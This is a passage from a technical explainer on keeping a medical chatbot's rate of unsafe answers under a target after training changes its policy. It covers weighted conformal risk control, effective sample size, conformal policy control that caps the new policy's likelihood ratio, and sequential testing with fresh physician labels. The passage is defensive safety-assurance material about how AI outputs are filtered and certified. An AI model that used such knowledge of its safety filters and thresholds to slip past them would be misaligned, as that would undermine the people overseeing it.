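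Their method gives each calibration case a probability proportional to its likelihood ratio. Suppose someone has shuffled the 199 labelled responses together with the new one from π. If all 200 had come from π₀, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Because the new one came from π, a response that is four times as likely under π as under π₀ is four times as likely to be the new one as a response with a ratio of 1. The rest of the conformal argument still holds with these unequal probabilities.

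Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to other losses. If wᵢ is the ratio for labelled response i and w is the ratio for the new response, the developer uses the highest τ that satisfies

[w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + wB] / [w₁ + … + wₙ + w] ≤ α

When every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary rule. Otherwise the threshold depends on the ratio of the response being filtered.

In the earlier example with 199 labels, a 5% target gave τ = 0.4, and the filter accepted nine of the 40 unsafe responses. Suppose training makes the ten unsafe responses with the lowest costs four times as likely, and multiplies the probability of each of the other 189 by 0.84, so that the weights still add up to 199. The weighted violation rate at τ = 0.4 is 36/199, or 18%. The new rule gives these thresholds:

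| Ratio of the new response | τ | Unsafe labelled responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | −1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | −1.9 | 1 |
| above 10.5 | rejects everything | 0 |

The last row shows a built-in cap. If a response is more than about ten times as likely under π as under π₀, its own weight is enough to break the 5% limit, so the filter rejects it whatever its cost. This excludes responses that π₀ gave too rarely for the labels to be informative.

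A developer who prefers a single threshold can cap the ratio at β and apply the ordinary rule to the weighted losses wᵢLᵢ, whose maximum is now βB. For β = 16 and α = 5%, the smallest usable calibration set is again 319, but weighting can help a lot above that minimum. With 199 labels and β = 4, calibrating in advance to 1.25% lets the filter accept one unsafe response. The weighted rule lets it accept six if the unsafe responses with low costs have ratios of about 1. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends weighting with capped ratios to losses that can rise and fall with the threshold, and also notes that large ratios may require larger calibration sets.

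The weighted rule's average guarantee assumes that π was fixed without using these labels. A policy trained against the threshold set using them needs the methods in the next section.

### Effective sample size

Weighted labels carry less information than the same number of unweighted ones, because a few large weights can dominate the result. A common estimate of what remains is

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

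In the example with 199 labels, it is about 135.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested both weighted conformal prediction and the effective sample size formula on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to favour certain conditions, then tried to cover 90% of the true values. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% on average and the weighted version 90.8%, though the weighted results varied more from split to split. The ordinary method had almost the same spread on unshifted data when it used only as many calibration points as the effective sample size, so the formula accounted for the extra variation.

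They also estimated the ratios with a classifier that learned to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs, and coverage averaged 91.0%. These inputs had only five features, however. A 200-token answer involves 200 successive choices, and small changes to each multiply. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal curve, 300 labels shrink as follows:

| KL per token | KL for 200 tokens | Effective sample size |
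|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 nats | 0.1 nats | about 246 |
| 0.005 nats | 1 nat | about 41 |
| 0.05 nats | 10 nats | one or two |

In the last row, the guarantee is still valid, but the filter would reject almost everything π wrote, because most of the labelled responses have become very unlikely under π and nearly all of π's new responses exceed the built-in cap. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond standard importance weights for the same reason, since their variance can be high when policies diverge.

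Recent work has improved the method for moderate shifts. Earlier analyses tied the guarantee for a single calibration set to the largest ratio. Pournaderi proves that, when the target is 5%, the main error term depends instead on the average ratio over the 5% of the test population where the ratio is largest. The maximum still affects smaller terms in the bound. In his example, a small group makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but about 1% of the test population, and the ratio is about 21 within the group and 0.99 elsewhere. Under an analysis based on the maximum, 2,100 labels would count as 100. The average over that 5% is 5.2, so the labels count as about 400.

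The alternative by Park and colleagues, which Pournaderi uses for comparison, keeps each labelled case with probability wᵢ/β and discards the rest. The remaining cases are a fair sample from the new distribution, so an ordinary confidence bound applies. But with 300 labels and β = 16, only about 19 cases would remain. The discarding is also random, so two analysts with the same labels could get different thresholds.

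Pournaderi also proves that, for any way of choosing a threshold, there is some distribution of scores for which the error rate misses its target by an amount that grows with √((1 + χ²)/n). If χ² is 7.26, as for best-of-16, matching the precision of 300 labels from an unchanged policy would take roughly 2,500 labels. Capping the largest ratios reduces the variance but adds a bias, which the developer can calculate and subtract from the target.

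*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds at every sample size simultaneously, so a developer can keep adding labels and recomputing the threshold. When the likelihood ratio is known, the safety margin depends on the weights of the labels collected so far.

### Measuring the change in scores

A large change in the text can be harmless. If π opens every answer with "Thank you for your question" and π₀ never did, the total-variation distance is 100% and the likelihood ratio is unbounded. Yet if the new opening affects neither the costs nor the physicians' verdicts, the violation rate stays the same.

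The bounds also apply to any summary of the responses that determines whether a violation occurred. One such summary is a violation score, which equals the cost if the response is unsafe and infinity if it is safe, so the violation rate is the probability that the score is below τ. The distance between two policies' distributions of violation scores is never greater than the distance between their distributions of text, and can be much smaller. Measuring it requires verdicts on whether π's responses are safe, because the distribution of costs can stay the same while the share of unsafe responses among the accepted ones triples.

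Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, base their bound on scores for this reason. They allow each calibration case to come from a different distribution and give it a fixed weight vᵢ between 0 and 1. If the cases are independent, the error rate exceeds α by at most

2 × [v₁d₁ + … + vₙdₙ] / [v₁ + … + vₙ + 1]

where dᵢ is the total-variation distance between case i and the new case. When all the labels come from π₀, this is about twice the distance in the simpler bound. It becomes useful when the labels come from several versions of the assistant.

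Suppose 200 labels come from an old version at a distance of 10% and 100 from a recent version at a distance of 1%. With equal weights, the error rate could exceed the target by up to 14 percentage points. Cutting the weight of the old labels from 1 to 0.1 reduces that to 5 points, but the effective sample size falls from 300 to about 141. The developer can set such weights knowing only which labels to trust more, but needs the distances to calculate how far the error rate could exceed the target. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends fixed weights to conformal risk control and gives the example of favouring recent observations in a time series.

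If nothing has changed, Barber and colleagues' method keeps its exact guarantee whatever fixed weights the developer chose. This is a clear advantage over likelihood ratios, which don't provide that guarantee when they are wrong.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) gives a robust method that treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in how labels depend on them. This is less conservative than guarding against every joint change within one limit. In the medical case, the policy change affects only the inputs and the developer can calculate it, so worst-case protection is needed only for other changes, such as physicians adopting stricter standards.

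A policy that learns to lower its costs slightly needs a different kind of bound. If π₀ never gives an unsafe response with a cost below −2.4 and π sometimes gives one at −2.5, the KL divergence between their violation scores is infinite, even though the cost has barely changed. *When Environments Shift* (2026) discusses divergence limits alongside an approach by Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move by up to ε and a share ρ of scores to change arbitrarily. The developer can then calibrate π₀ to α − ρ and lower the resulting threshold by ε.

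With the 199 labels, α = 5%, ρ = 1% and ε = 0.2, calibrating to α − ρ = 4% gives τ = −0.1, and subtracting ε lowers it to −0.3. The filter then accepts six of π₀'s unsafe responses instead of nine. The bound holds for a policy whose reworded unsafe answers score up to 0.2 lower, however much the wording changes, but not for one that uses a phrase that lowers the score by a full point.

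## Calibrating how far the policy may move

The developer can keep the filter's threshold when the policy changes and use the labels to limit the policy instead. The assistant then answers from a compromise between π₀ and the trained policy π, and the physicians' verdicts determine how close to π the compromise may be. Prinster and colleagues presented this method, conformal policy control (CPC), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its guarantee covers the policy that answers patients, but it includes an extra term and relies on probabilities that are hard to compute for long texts.

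### Choosing a policy by its estimated risk

Weighting each label by its likelihood ratio gives an estimate of the violation rate for any policy the developer fixed beforehand. A problem arises when the developer uses these estimates to choose which policy to deploy, because the weights depend on the deployed policy and that choice now depends on the weighted labels.

Suppose training has produced 20 candidate policies, each with a true violation rate of 7%, and the estimates have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Each candidate has a 9% chance of appearing to meet a 5% target. If the estimates were independent, at least one of the 20 would appear to meet it 85% of the time, and the developer would deploy that one. Real candidates share the same labels, so the chance is lower, but the selection bias remains. Prinster and colleagues connect this bias to the optimizer's curse from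 decision theory, which arises even if every estimate is right on average.

### From one round of feedback to many

Prinster and colleagues credit Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues with first formalizing feedback covariate shift, in 2022, for the design of biological molecules. Researchers measure some molecules, train a model on the results and use it to choose the next molecule to test. Different measurements would have led to a different choice, so the likelihood ratio depends on the data it reweights.

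Weighted conformal prediction can handle one round of this, but it requires training many policies. Suppose the developer trained π on the 300 labelled responses, and someone then shuffled the new response in with them. To find how likely a given response is to be the new one, the developer must estimate how likely a policy trained on the other 300 would have been to write it, which takes a separate trained policy for each of the 301 responses.

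Calibrating over several rounds is harder still, because each policy learns from responses generated by earlier policies. In 2023, Stanton and colleagues used conformal prediction in repeated optimization but noted that the theory didn't yet cover it. A 2024 paper by Prinster, Stanton, Liu and Saria extended the weights to any data distribution, including many rounds of feedback. The weight of a response is the probability that it came last, summed over every order in which the data could have arrived, and even ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

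All this work takes the policy as given, whereas CPC selects a policy that depends only slightly on the calibration labels. The developer trains π on separate data, so these labels influence the deployed policy only through a single number, and the theorem includes a term for that influence.

### Losses that can rise and fall

Ordinary conformal risk control requires a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens. A policy's violation rate can fall as well as rise as the policy moves from π₀ towards π, because training may favour unsafe responses at one stage and safe ones at another. Prinster and colleagues therefore first extend the method to losses that rise and fall, and call the result generalized conformal risk control (gCRC).

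Their example is a filter for the individual claims in a medical answer. The loss is the share of retained claims that are false. Suppose an answer has four claims that, in order of decreasing confidence, are true, false, true and true. Keeping only the first gives a loss of 0%, the first two 50%, the first three 33%, and all four 25%.

Now suppose that the average loss over the calibration set, including the usual correction for the unseen case, is as follows at five thresholds:

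| Threshold | 1 (strictest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted average loss | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4.5% | 9% |

With a 5% target, the ordinary rule chooses threshold 4, the least strict one that passes. But the loss may have dipped there by chance, and the rule's proof doesn't cover losses that can fall as the threshold loosens. The generalized rule starts at the strict end, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed, which is 2. If the loss never falls as the threshold loosens, both rules choose the same threshold.

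Caution alone doesn't restore the guarantee. Prinster and colleagues show this with three cases, two of which serve as the calibration set while the other is new. Here are the losses when the target is 10% and the maximum loss is 15%:

| Setting | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cautious | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Bold | 7.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Boldest | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

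The rule allows the two calibration losses to total at most 3 × 10% − 15% = 15%. If case 1 is new, the other two stay within that limit at every setting, so the rule chooses the boldest setting, where case 1 has a loss of 15%. If case 2 is new, the rule stops at the bold setting, and if case 3 is new, it stops at the cautious one; the new case also has a loss of 15% in both.

The example fails because exchanging one case for another changes the chosen setting, and the loss changes sharply with the setting. The theorem limits both effects:

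expected loss ≤ α + Kε

K is the most that any loss can change per unit of the threshold, and ε is the average distance the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case replaces another. If K is 2 and ε is 0.003, the extra term is 0.6 percentage points. The theorem also requires a setting at which every loss is at most α. If the developer knows K, it can lower the target in advance by enough to offset the extra term.

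For the medical test, Prinster and colleagues used MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with reference answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses, GPT-4o split them into claims, and the labels recorded whether the reference answer supported each claim. Over 25 random splits, gCRC kept the average share of false claims at or below every target tested. It also retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more.

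One alternative was Learn then Test, which is stricter because it gives a high-probability guarantee. The other replaced each answer's loss with its highest loss at any equally strict or stricter threshold, so that ordinary conformal risk control would apply. This can greatly overstate the loss. If the most confident claim in an answer is false, keeping only that claim gives a loss of 100%, and the answer is assigned the same loss at every looser threshold, even if the next nine claims are true.

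The result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. The share of false claims jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold, so no finite K exists on a continuous scale. On a grid of thresholds K is finite, but it can be so large that Kε guarantees little. The labels also don't capture the failure in the fever example, because an answer that omits the warning about young infants may contain no false claims.

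### Capping the likelihood ratio

CPC applies the same search to a family of policies. For a cap β, the capped policy is

π_β(y | x) = min[π(y | x), β × π₀(y | x)] / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. A very small β gives back π₀, and a very large one gives π. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a β small enough that π_β equals π₀.
2. Weight each labelled response by π_β(y | x)/π₀(y | x).
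3. Add an imaginary next response with the maximum loss and the largest weight that any response could have.
4. If the weighted average loss is at most α, raise β and repeat. At the first failure, return to the last β that passed.
5. Sample the assistant's answers from the capped policy with that β.

Written out, the test in step 4 is

[w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max × B] / [w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max] ≤ α

The imaginary response in step 3 is necessary because the developer chooses the policy before the policy has generated any responses. The earlier weighted rule filtered responses that already existed, so it could use their actual ratios.

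An invented example shows the steps at work. Suppose parents ask only the question about the feverish baby, the assistant has four possible answers, and all four pass the filter:

| Answer | Label | π₀ | π | Ratio π/π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "see a doctor" | safe | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| B: brief advice with the warning | safe | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| C: detailed advice with the warning | safe | 6% | 24% | 4 |
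| D: detailed advice without the warning | unsafe | 4% | 36% | 9 |

Training has raised the violation rate from 4% to 36%. The calibration set contains 100 answers from π₀, in exactly these proportions. The target is 10%.

At β = 1, the cap lowers C from 24% to 6% and D from 36% to 4%, while A stays at 10% and B at 30%. These add up to 50%, so dividing by Z = 0.5 gives 20%, 60%, 12% and 8%. Each labelled D has a weight of 8/4 = 2, which is also the largest possible weight. The four labelled D answers contribute 8, the imaginary answer contributes 2, and all the weights add up to 102. The estimate is 10/102, or 9.8%, so β = 1 passes. The other values on a coarse grid give:

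| β | A | B | C | D (true violation rate) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 40% | 6% | 4% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 28.6% | 57.1% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 50% | 20% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| 9 | 10% | 30% | 24% | 36% | 41.3% |

The search stops at β = 2 and returns to β = 1. Patients get the unsafe answer 8% of the time rather than 36%. They also get the detailed safe answer only 12% of the time, compared with 24% under π, because the cap depends on how much training has favoured an answer and so treats C and D alike. The labels affect only the value of β.

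The true violation rate can rise and then fall as β increases. Suppose training had instead raised C to 52% and D to only 8%, leaving A at 10% and B at 30%. The capped policy would give D 13.3% of the time at β = 2, but π would give it only 8% of the time. A developer searching upwards from π₀ would stop before β = 2 and never reach π, which would have met the target.

### Sampling from the capped policy

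Rejection sampling avoids the need to compute Z(x) at deployment, which would be infeasible because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible medical answers. The assistant drafts an answer from π and keeps it with probability min(1, β × π₀/π). Otherwise, it discards the answer and drafts another. With β = 1, it always keeps A and B, and keeps C one time in four and D one time in nine. On average, half of all drafts are kept, so each answer takes two drafts. For small β, drafting from π₀ and accepting in proportion to the capped ratio is more efficient.

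The developer can change the risk target without retraining anything. Prinster and colleagues contrast CPC with methods such as Chittepu and colleagues', which can certify the policy they return but can't make an existing unsafe policy safe enough to use. CPC can restrain a policy that someone else trained, but it needs extra computation for each answer.

The number of drafts needed per answer grows with the distance between the policies. If the logarithms of the likelihood ratios are normally distributed, then at β = 1 the assistant needs about 1.2 drafts per answer for a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, 2.1 for 1 nat, and 40 for the 10 nats in the earlier 200-token example.

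As under the earlier weighted rule, the number of labels also limits the largest weight. With 300 labels and a 5% target, the limit is about 16. In the 10-nat case, the largest weight at β = 1 is about 40, so the search would have to stop at a β of about 0.14 or lower. The assistant would then mostly give the kinds of answers π₀ already gave, and much of the benefit of training would be lost.

### The theorem and its conditions

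The guarantee for CPC is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one labelled case replaces another. The original theorem for thresholds needed the loss to change smoothly, which the developer can't check without knowing how patients will be affected. Here only the policy has to change smoothly, and the cap ensures that it does. Doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any answer.

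In the example with 100 labels, exchanging one labelled B for another D raises the estimate at β = 1 to 11.7%, so the chosen β falls from 1 to 0.5. This is a relative change of 100%, because the smaller value is the denominator. If one exchange in 25 had this effect and the others had none, ε would be 4% and the bound would be 13.6% instead of 10%. A finer grid can reduce the change. Without any rounding, the same exchange lowers β from 1.03 to 0.82, a change of 25%, and the bound becomes 10.9%. Prinster and colleagues add that the developer could lower the target to offset the added term, as with gCRC.

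The theorem also requires π₀ to have a true violation rate of at most α. A threshold from ordinary conformal risk control doesn't guarantee this, and nearly half of the hospitals in the earlier example had a rate above their 5% target. Certifying π₀ with a high-probability bound gives the developer better grounds for relying on it. The developer also needs π₀'s violation rate to be well below the target. In the four-answer example, the rate is 4.95% against a target of 5%, so the search ends very close to where it began.

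Both policies must assign a computable probability to every response, and neither may give zero probability to a response that the other can give. A language model that samples only from the most likely next tokens can violate the second condition. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a very small share of π₀ into the new policy π so that it can give every response π₀ can. The distribution of prompts must also stay the same. If parents start asking about a new illness, the developer may have to recalibrate or accept a wider gap between the bound and the target.

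A developer who has used the 300 verdicts to set τ and then trained π against it can't also use them to calibrate β under the theorem, because they have influenced π. Setting aside 150 of them for calibration from the start would leave fewer labels for each task and lower the largest usable weight at a 5% target from about 16 to about eight.

Finally, the theorem assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues don't have in practice. They estimate Z from samples and take w_max to be the largest weight in a sample, although a rarer response could have a larger one. After several rounds, they also treat all past policies as a single mixture to avoid summing over every order of the data. This last approximation is unnecessary in the first round, when π₀ generated all the labelled responses and the weights are ordinary likelihood ratios. The other two are still needed, and the paper has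 no theorem that bounds how much they can add to the violation rate.

### Choosing data and designing sequences

The experiments on CPC replace medical answers with tasks in which a program can check every violation. One task is active learning, in which a model chooses which records to learn from next. Prinster and colleagues used three datasets, on robot arm movement, noise from aircraft wing sections and healthcare use. The model prioritised the records it was most uncertain about. The researchers deliberately made the task difficult by defining records that departed from the main pattern in the data as likely to be infeasible, since the model also tended to prioritise those records.

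With a target of α = 0.2, CPC kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without control. Prinster and colleagues suggest that avoiding infeasible regions made better use of the samples. Each choice changed the model that made the next one, so the result is an encouraging sign of how CPC handles feedback. However, one violation in five is far above what a hospital would accept.

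The experiment on sequence design is closer to language-model training. A transformer with 14 million parameters generated sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic test function scored them by how fully each contained four hidden patterns. The function imitates protein design, where many sequences can't be made. The researchers first trained the model on pairs in which one sequence improved on the other. In each later round, they sampled from the current policy, scored the results and trained again with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

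Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. CPC kept it in line with the chosen target while scores continued to improve. Moderate control performed slightly better than no control, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts on sequences that could earn nothing. But this advantage appeared at targets above 0.6, which still allow most sequences to be infeasible. It is a reason to avoid wasted attempts, but it is little evidence of how the policy would perform under a 1% or 5% safety limit.

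The researchers also compared CPC with a standard method for searching under unknown constraints. The standard method's violation rate in early rounds was above 40% at all three sampling temperatures they tried. With a 40% target, CPC kept the rate well below the target and achieved similar or better rewards. Users of the standard method can't set a violation rate directly, so they would have to keep trying temperatures, and every trial would produce more violations.

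None of these tests had people judge whether a response was safe. The sequence model is a language model only in the sense that it predicts symbols one after another. The medical question-answering test used real chatbot answers, but it filtered the claims of a fixed model. There is therefore still no evidence of how CPC performs on long answers from a chatbot trained with feedback.

### A guarantee for the deployed policy

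CPC limits the average risk over possible calibration sets, so a hospital with one calibration set could still deploy a policy whose risk exceeds α. Guo and colleagues extend the approach so that the risk of the deployed policy stays below α with probability 1 − δ as the amount of data grows. They also replace CPC's mixture of past policies with a different approximation to the weights.

The approximation starts with a table that has one row for each policy and one column for each response, including an imaginary next one. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to the response. The Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard method for rescaling tables, repeatedly adjusts the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. The weights are then the entries in the new policy's row. This keeps the basic logic of a shuffle, in which responses and places are matched one to one, without listing every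 possible order.

The approximation can be poor with very little data. Suppose there is one labelled response from π₀ and one imaginary response from π. Under π₀, the labelled response has probability 40% and the imaginary one 10%, and under π these are reversed. The original order has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the swapped order 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the exact weight of the labelled response is 0.01/0.17, or 6%. Sinkhorn scaling gives it 20%. Guo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the effect of such errors shrinks as data accumulate, and they report small errors in their tests.

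Even the exact calculation in this example is simplified. If the responses had arrived in another order, training would have produced different policies, and the true weights would have to account for those policies. Guo and colleagues call that infeasible, so they hold the policies fixed and rearrange only the responses.

The high-probability guarantee comes from a safety margin that covers every candidate policy at once. For each candidate, the developer calculates the weighted risk and how much each labelled case contributes to its uncertainty. The developer then multiplies each contribution by a random number from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate and records the largest total. After a few thousand repetitions, the margin for 95% confidence is the value that 95% of the recorded totals don't exceed. The developer may deploy any candidate whose estimated risk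 plus this margin is at most α. If none qualifies, the assistant returns to a policy already known to be safe.

Suppose six of 300 equally weighted responses are violations. The estimate is 2.3% if we count the imaginary next response as a violation too. The margin would be 1.4 percentage points for a single candidate and 2.4 for 20 candidates with unrelated errors. Similar candidates have similar errors, and their margin falls between these values because the method uses the same random numbers for all of them. A Bonferroni correction would count 20 separate chances of error however similar the candidates were.

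This guarantee is only asymptotic, like the normal approximation that Chen and colleagues used. With 300 equally weighted labels, no violations and one candidate, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.9%, slightly less than the exact binomial bound of 1.0%. The difference is small, but this is an easy case in which the policy has not changed.

The other conditions are harder for a medical assistant to meet. The list of candidates must be finite and fixed, and the policies must converge as the rounds continue, so the theorem is most secure once feedback has almost stopped changing the policy. Every possible action also needs some minimum probability under every policy. This is reasonable for a choice between four options, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token answers, so the minimum could be at most one in 125 trillion. The error terms in the proof grow as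 this minimum shrinks, and for answers of ordinary length they would be far too large for a meaningful guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

### Tests on diagnosis and safety questions

Guo and colleagues tested the average-risk version of their method on a breast cancer dataset. The policy labels each tumour malignant or benign, and the risk is the share of malignant tumours it misses, with a limit of 4%. The system began with only 50 cases, half of them for calibration, and gained 20 in each round. Over 500 runs, the average miss rate stayed below the limit from the start, while a version with ordinary importance weights needed much more data to get below it. Here the system did learn from its own earlier rounds, so the test includes real feedback covariate shift, but the policy chose between two labels rather than generating free text.

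For safe question answering, the researchers used SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of safety concern. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, proposed an option, and a separate classifier estimated whether it was correct. The system gave the answer if that estimate reached a threshold and abstained otherwise. The researchers aimed to keep the error rate among answered questions, which corresponds to the unsafe share of accepted answers, at or below 10% in at least 80% of calibration histories.

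The candidates were different thresholds for the same model, so this experiment closely resembles the original problem of recalibrating a filter after training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4,409 questions and saved 11 versions, including the one before fine-tuning. They started calibration with 512 labelled answers from the first version and added at least 128 at each later version. They repeated the process 200 times. Their high-probability method met its requirement and had the lowest error rate of the methods compared, but it gave fewer correct answers in total than the alternatives.

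Several details limit what a medical developer can take from this. Guo and colleagues fixed the sequence of model versions in advance, so no calibration result influenced training, and they state that the experiment doesn't involve feedback covariate shift. They drew the calibration answers from the same 2,464 questions used for the main results, and used a separate set of questions only as a secondary check. They counted a calibration as meeting the target even if it made the system abstain on every question. The correct options came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas physicians would have to judge each new free-text answer.

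The comparison with CPC is also incomplete, because Guo and colleagues used CPC's rule for choosing among candidates but left out its blending of the new policy with the safe one. The result therefore shows the value of a safety margin when choosing a threshold, but not that the new method would outperform the full CPC method.

They also repeated the MedLFQA test, with 4,805 answers containing 81,196 claims and 1,000 random splits. The gCRC rule kept more true claims than the high-probability method, but it didn't reliably keep the share of false claims below the target in individual splits, which it doesn't guarantee. Learn then Test did, but it discarded more true claims. In another comparison, Learn then Test met the target in nearly every run even when the required confidence was only 60%, while the bootstrap margin shrank as the required confidence fell. A hospital that wanted 99% confidence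 would gain less from that flexibility and have more reason to worry about a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

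## Testing and recalibrating with fresh labels

Once training is over, the developer can also have physicians judge a new sample of π's own responses instead of relying on labels from π₀. The new labels restore the guarantee for the current π, but each further round of training requires more.

### Labelling the trained policy's responses

Suppose the developer has finished training π and kept the filter at τ = 0.4. The developer draws 300 new patient questions and runs the complete system on each, including any selection among several candidates. Physicians then judge the answers that patients would have received.

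With π and τ now fixed, the 300 new responses and the next patient's response are independent draws from the same process, so they are exchangeable. This holds however the developer arrived at π, even though the old labels influenced it. It requires only that the questions played no part in training and come from the same mix that patients will ask.

If physicians find no more than eight violations in 300 responses, the developer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is at most 5%. Physicians can skip the responses that the filter rejects, because a rejected response can't be a violation. If the filter accepts 240 of the 300, they read only those 240.

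Suppose the physicians find 21 violations, so the test fails. The developer can use the same labels to lower τ until only eight of the 21 unsafe responses pass. The rule by Bates and colleagues covers every threshold at once, so choosing τ this way doesn't reduce the confidence level. Lowering τ also requires no new labels, since a stricter filter accepts only responses that physicians have already read. But the developer can't then train π against the new threshold, because that would produce a new, untested policy.

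A safe policy can fail too. The smallest test that certifies a 1% violation rate with 95% confidence takes 299 labels and allows no violations, and even good policies often fail it:

| True violation rate | Passes with 299 labels, none unsafe | Passes with 1,049 labels, at most five unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

A developer who expects a rate of about 0.5% should therefore plan for several thousand labels, or accept the risk of discarding a policy that was safe enough.

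### Paying for repeated tests

The 5% error applies to a single test. Suppose the developer trains 20 policies in succession, tests each with 299 fresh labels and deploys any that passes. If all 20 have violation rates just above 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Splitting the error equally among the rounds solves this. Each test then has an allowed error of 5%/20 = 0.25%, and the number of labels it needs is

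ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) ≈ 597

The 20 rounds take 11,940 labels in total, about twice as many as without the correction. The number of labels per round grows slowly with the number of rounds. With 100 rounds, each would take 757 labels. Most of the labels are needed because every policy is labelled afresh.

The error can be split unequally. A developer who expects to succeed at the first attempt can allow a 4% chance of error in the first test and keep 1% for a second. The first test then takes 321 labels, only 22 more than a single test with the full 5% would, and the second takes 459.

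Fixed-sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* uses for thresholds, can also be applied to policies. The developer tests each new policy at the full 5% level and stops for good at the first failure. The chance of ever deploying a policy with a rate above 1% is then at most 5%, because the first such policy would have to pass its test. Each round can therefore use 299 labels, however many rounds there are. However, a false alarm ends the programme. A series of policies with true rates of 0.1% would pass all 20 rounds of the 299-label test about once in 400 attempts. With the 1,049-label test, it would pass all 20 more than 98% of the time.

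If the 20 policies are checkpoints from one training run, the developer can avoid most of this by using the cost model, a judge model and a small pilot sample to help pick one checkpoint. Only that checkpoint needs the final test. Bias in the choice doesn't invalidate the test, because the final labels had no influence on the choice.

If the developer uses the same labels to choose a checkpoint and to test it, the test result tends to look too good, because the checkpoint was chosen partly for its luck on those questions. Reusing the questions with new verdicts is safer, and splitting the error still works when all 20 checkpoints answer the same 597 questions. But if the developer adds the failed fever questions to the training data, the next checkpoint will do better on them than on questions it wasn't trained on.

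### Looking at the results early

Adding labels after a disappointing result also raises the chance of passing a policy that should fail. A test of a 1% violation rate needs 299 labels if it allows no violations and 473 if it allows one. Suppose a developer starts with 299 labels, finds one violation, and collects another 174 to try to pass the larger test. With this second attempt available, a policy with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

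A sequential test lets the developer check after every label. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each response without a violation multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.1. The policy passes if the score ever reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of the result at a violation rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A policy with no violations passes after 332 labels, compared with 299 in the fixed test. A policy with one violation passes after 587 labels.

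The score must restart at 1 for each new policy, so a sequential test doesn't reduce the number of rounds. If 20 policies share the 5% error equally, each score must reach 400, which takes at least 663 labels.

### Adding old labels to new ones

Each round is expensive, so the developer may want to reuse the labels from earlier rounds. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when old cases have influenced the scores they help to calibrate. The paper's stages are successive requirements on one case, such as stock levels along a supply chain, rather than successive policies. But the same problem arises if the developer retrains the cost model on physicians' labels and then reuses those labels to set τ.

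Suppose the developer retrains the cost model on 300 unsafe responses, physicians then find 99 new ones, and the target miss rate is 5%. The ordinary rule, applied to all 399, sets τ at the 20th-lowest cost, so the filter accepts 19 of them. In the worst case, the retrained model gives all 300 old responses high costs, so all 19 are new. A future unsafe response then has a 20% chance of passing.

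To guard against this, the filter may accept only four of the 399, the same number as with the 99 new responses alone. In the worst case, the 300 old labels therefore don't help calibration. Yang and colleagues express this as a loss of one rank for each reused case. With no fresh cases, only a threshold that blocks everything is guaranteed to meet the target.

Fixed scores are much easier to handle. Yang and colleagues show that the same cases can calibrate several successive requirements exactly if each stage excludes the case that set the previous threshold. Including that case causes a small error. In their example with 40 cases and two 50% requirements, the chance of meeting both is 24.4% instead of 25%.

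They also propose a compromise called blocked reuse, which uses the same labels for every threshold chosen between two rounds of retraining. The medical developer would then collect fresh labels whenever the cost model changes, but not whenever the hospital asks for a different threshold. In a simulated supply chain with three stages, using fresh cases at every stage met all the requirements 81.98% of the time, against a target of 81.82%. The average cost was 5.5% lower than with a Bonferroni correction.

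### A test scored by the cost model

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method by Chittepu and colleagues that can return "No Solution Found", builds a test of this kind into training. It divides the prompts into a large set for training and a smaller one for the safety test. Training maximizes reward subject to

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ d

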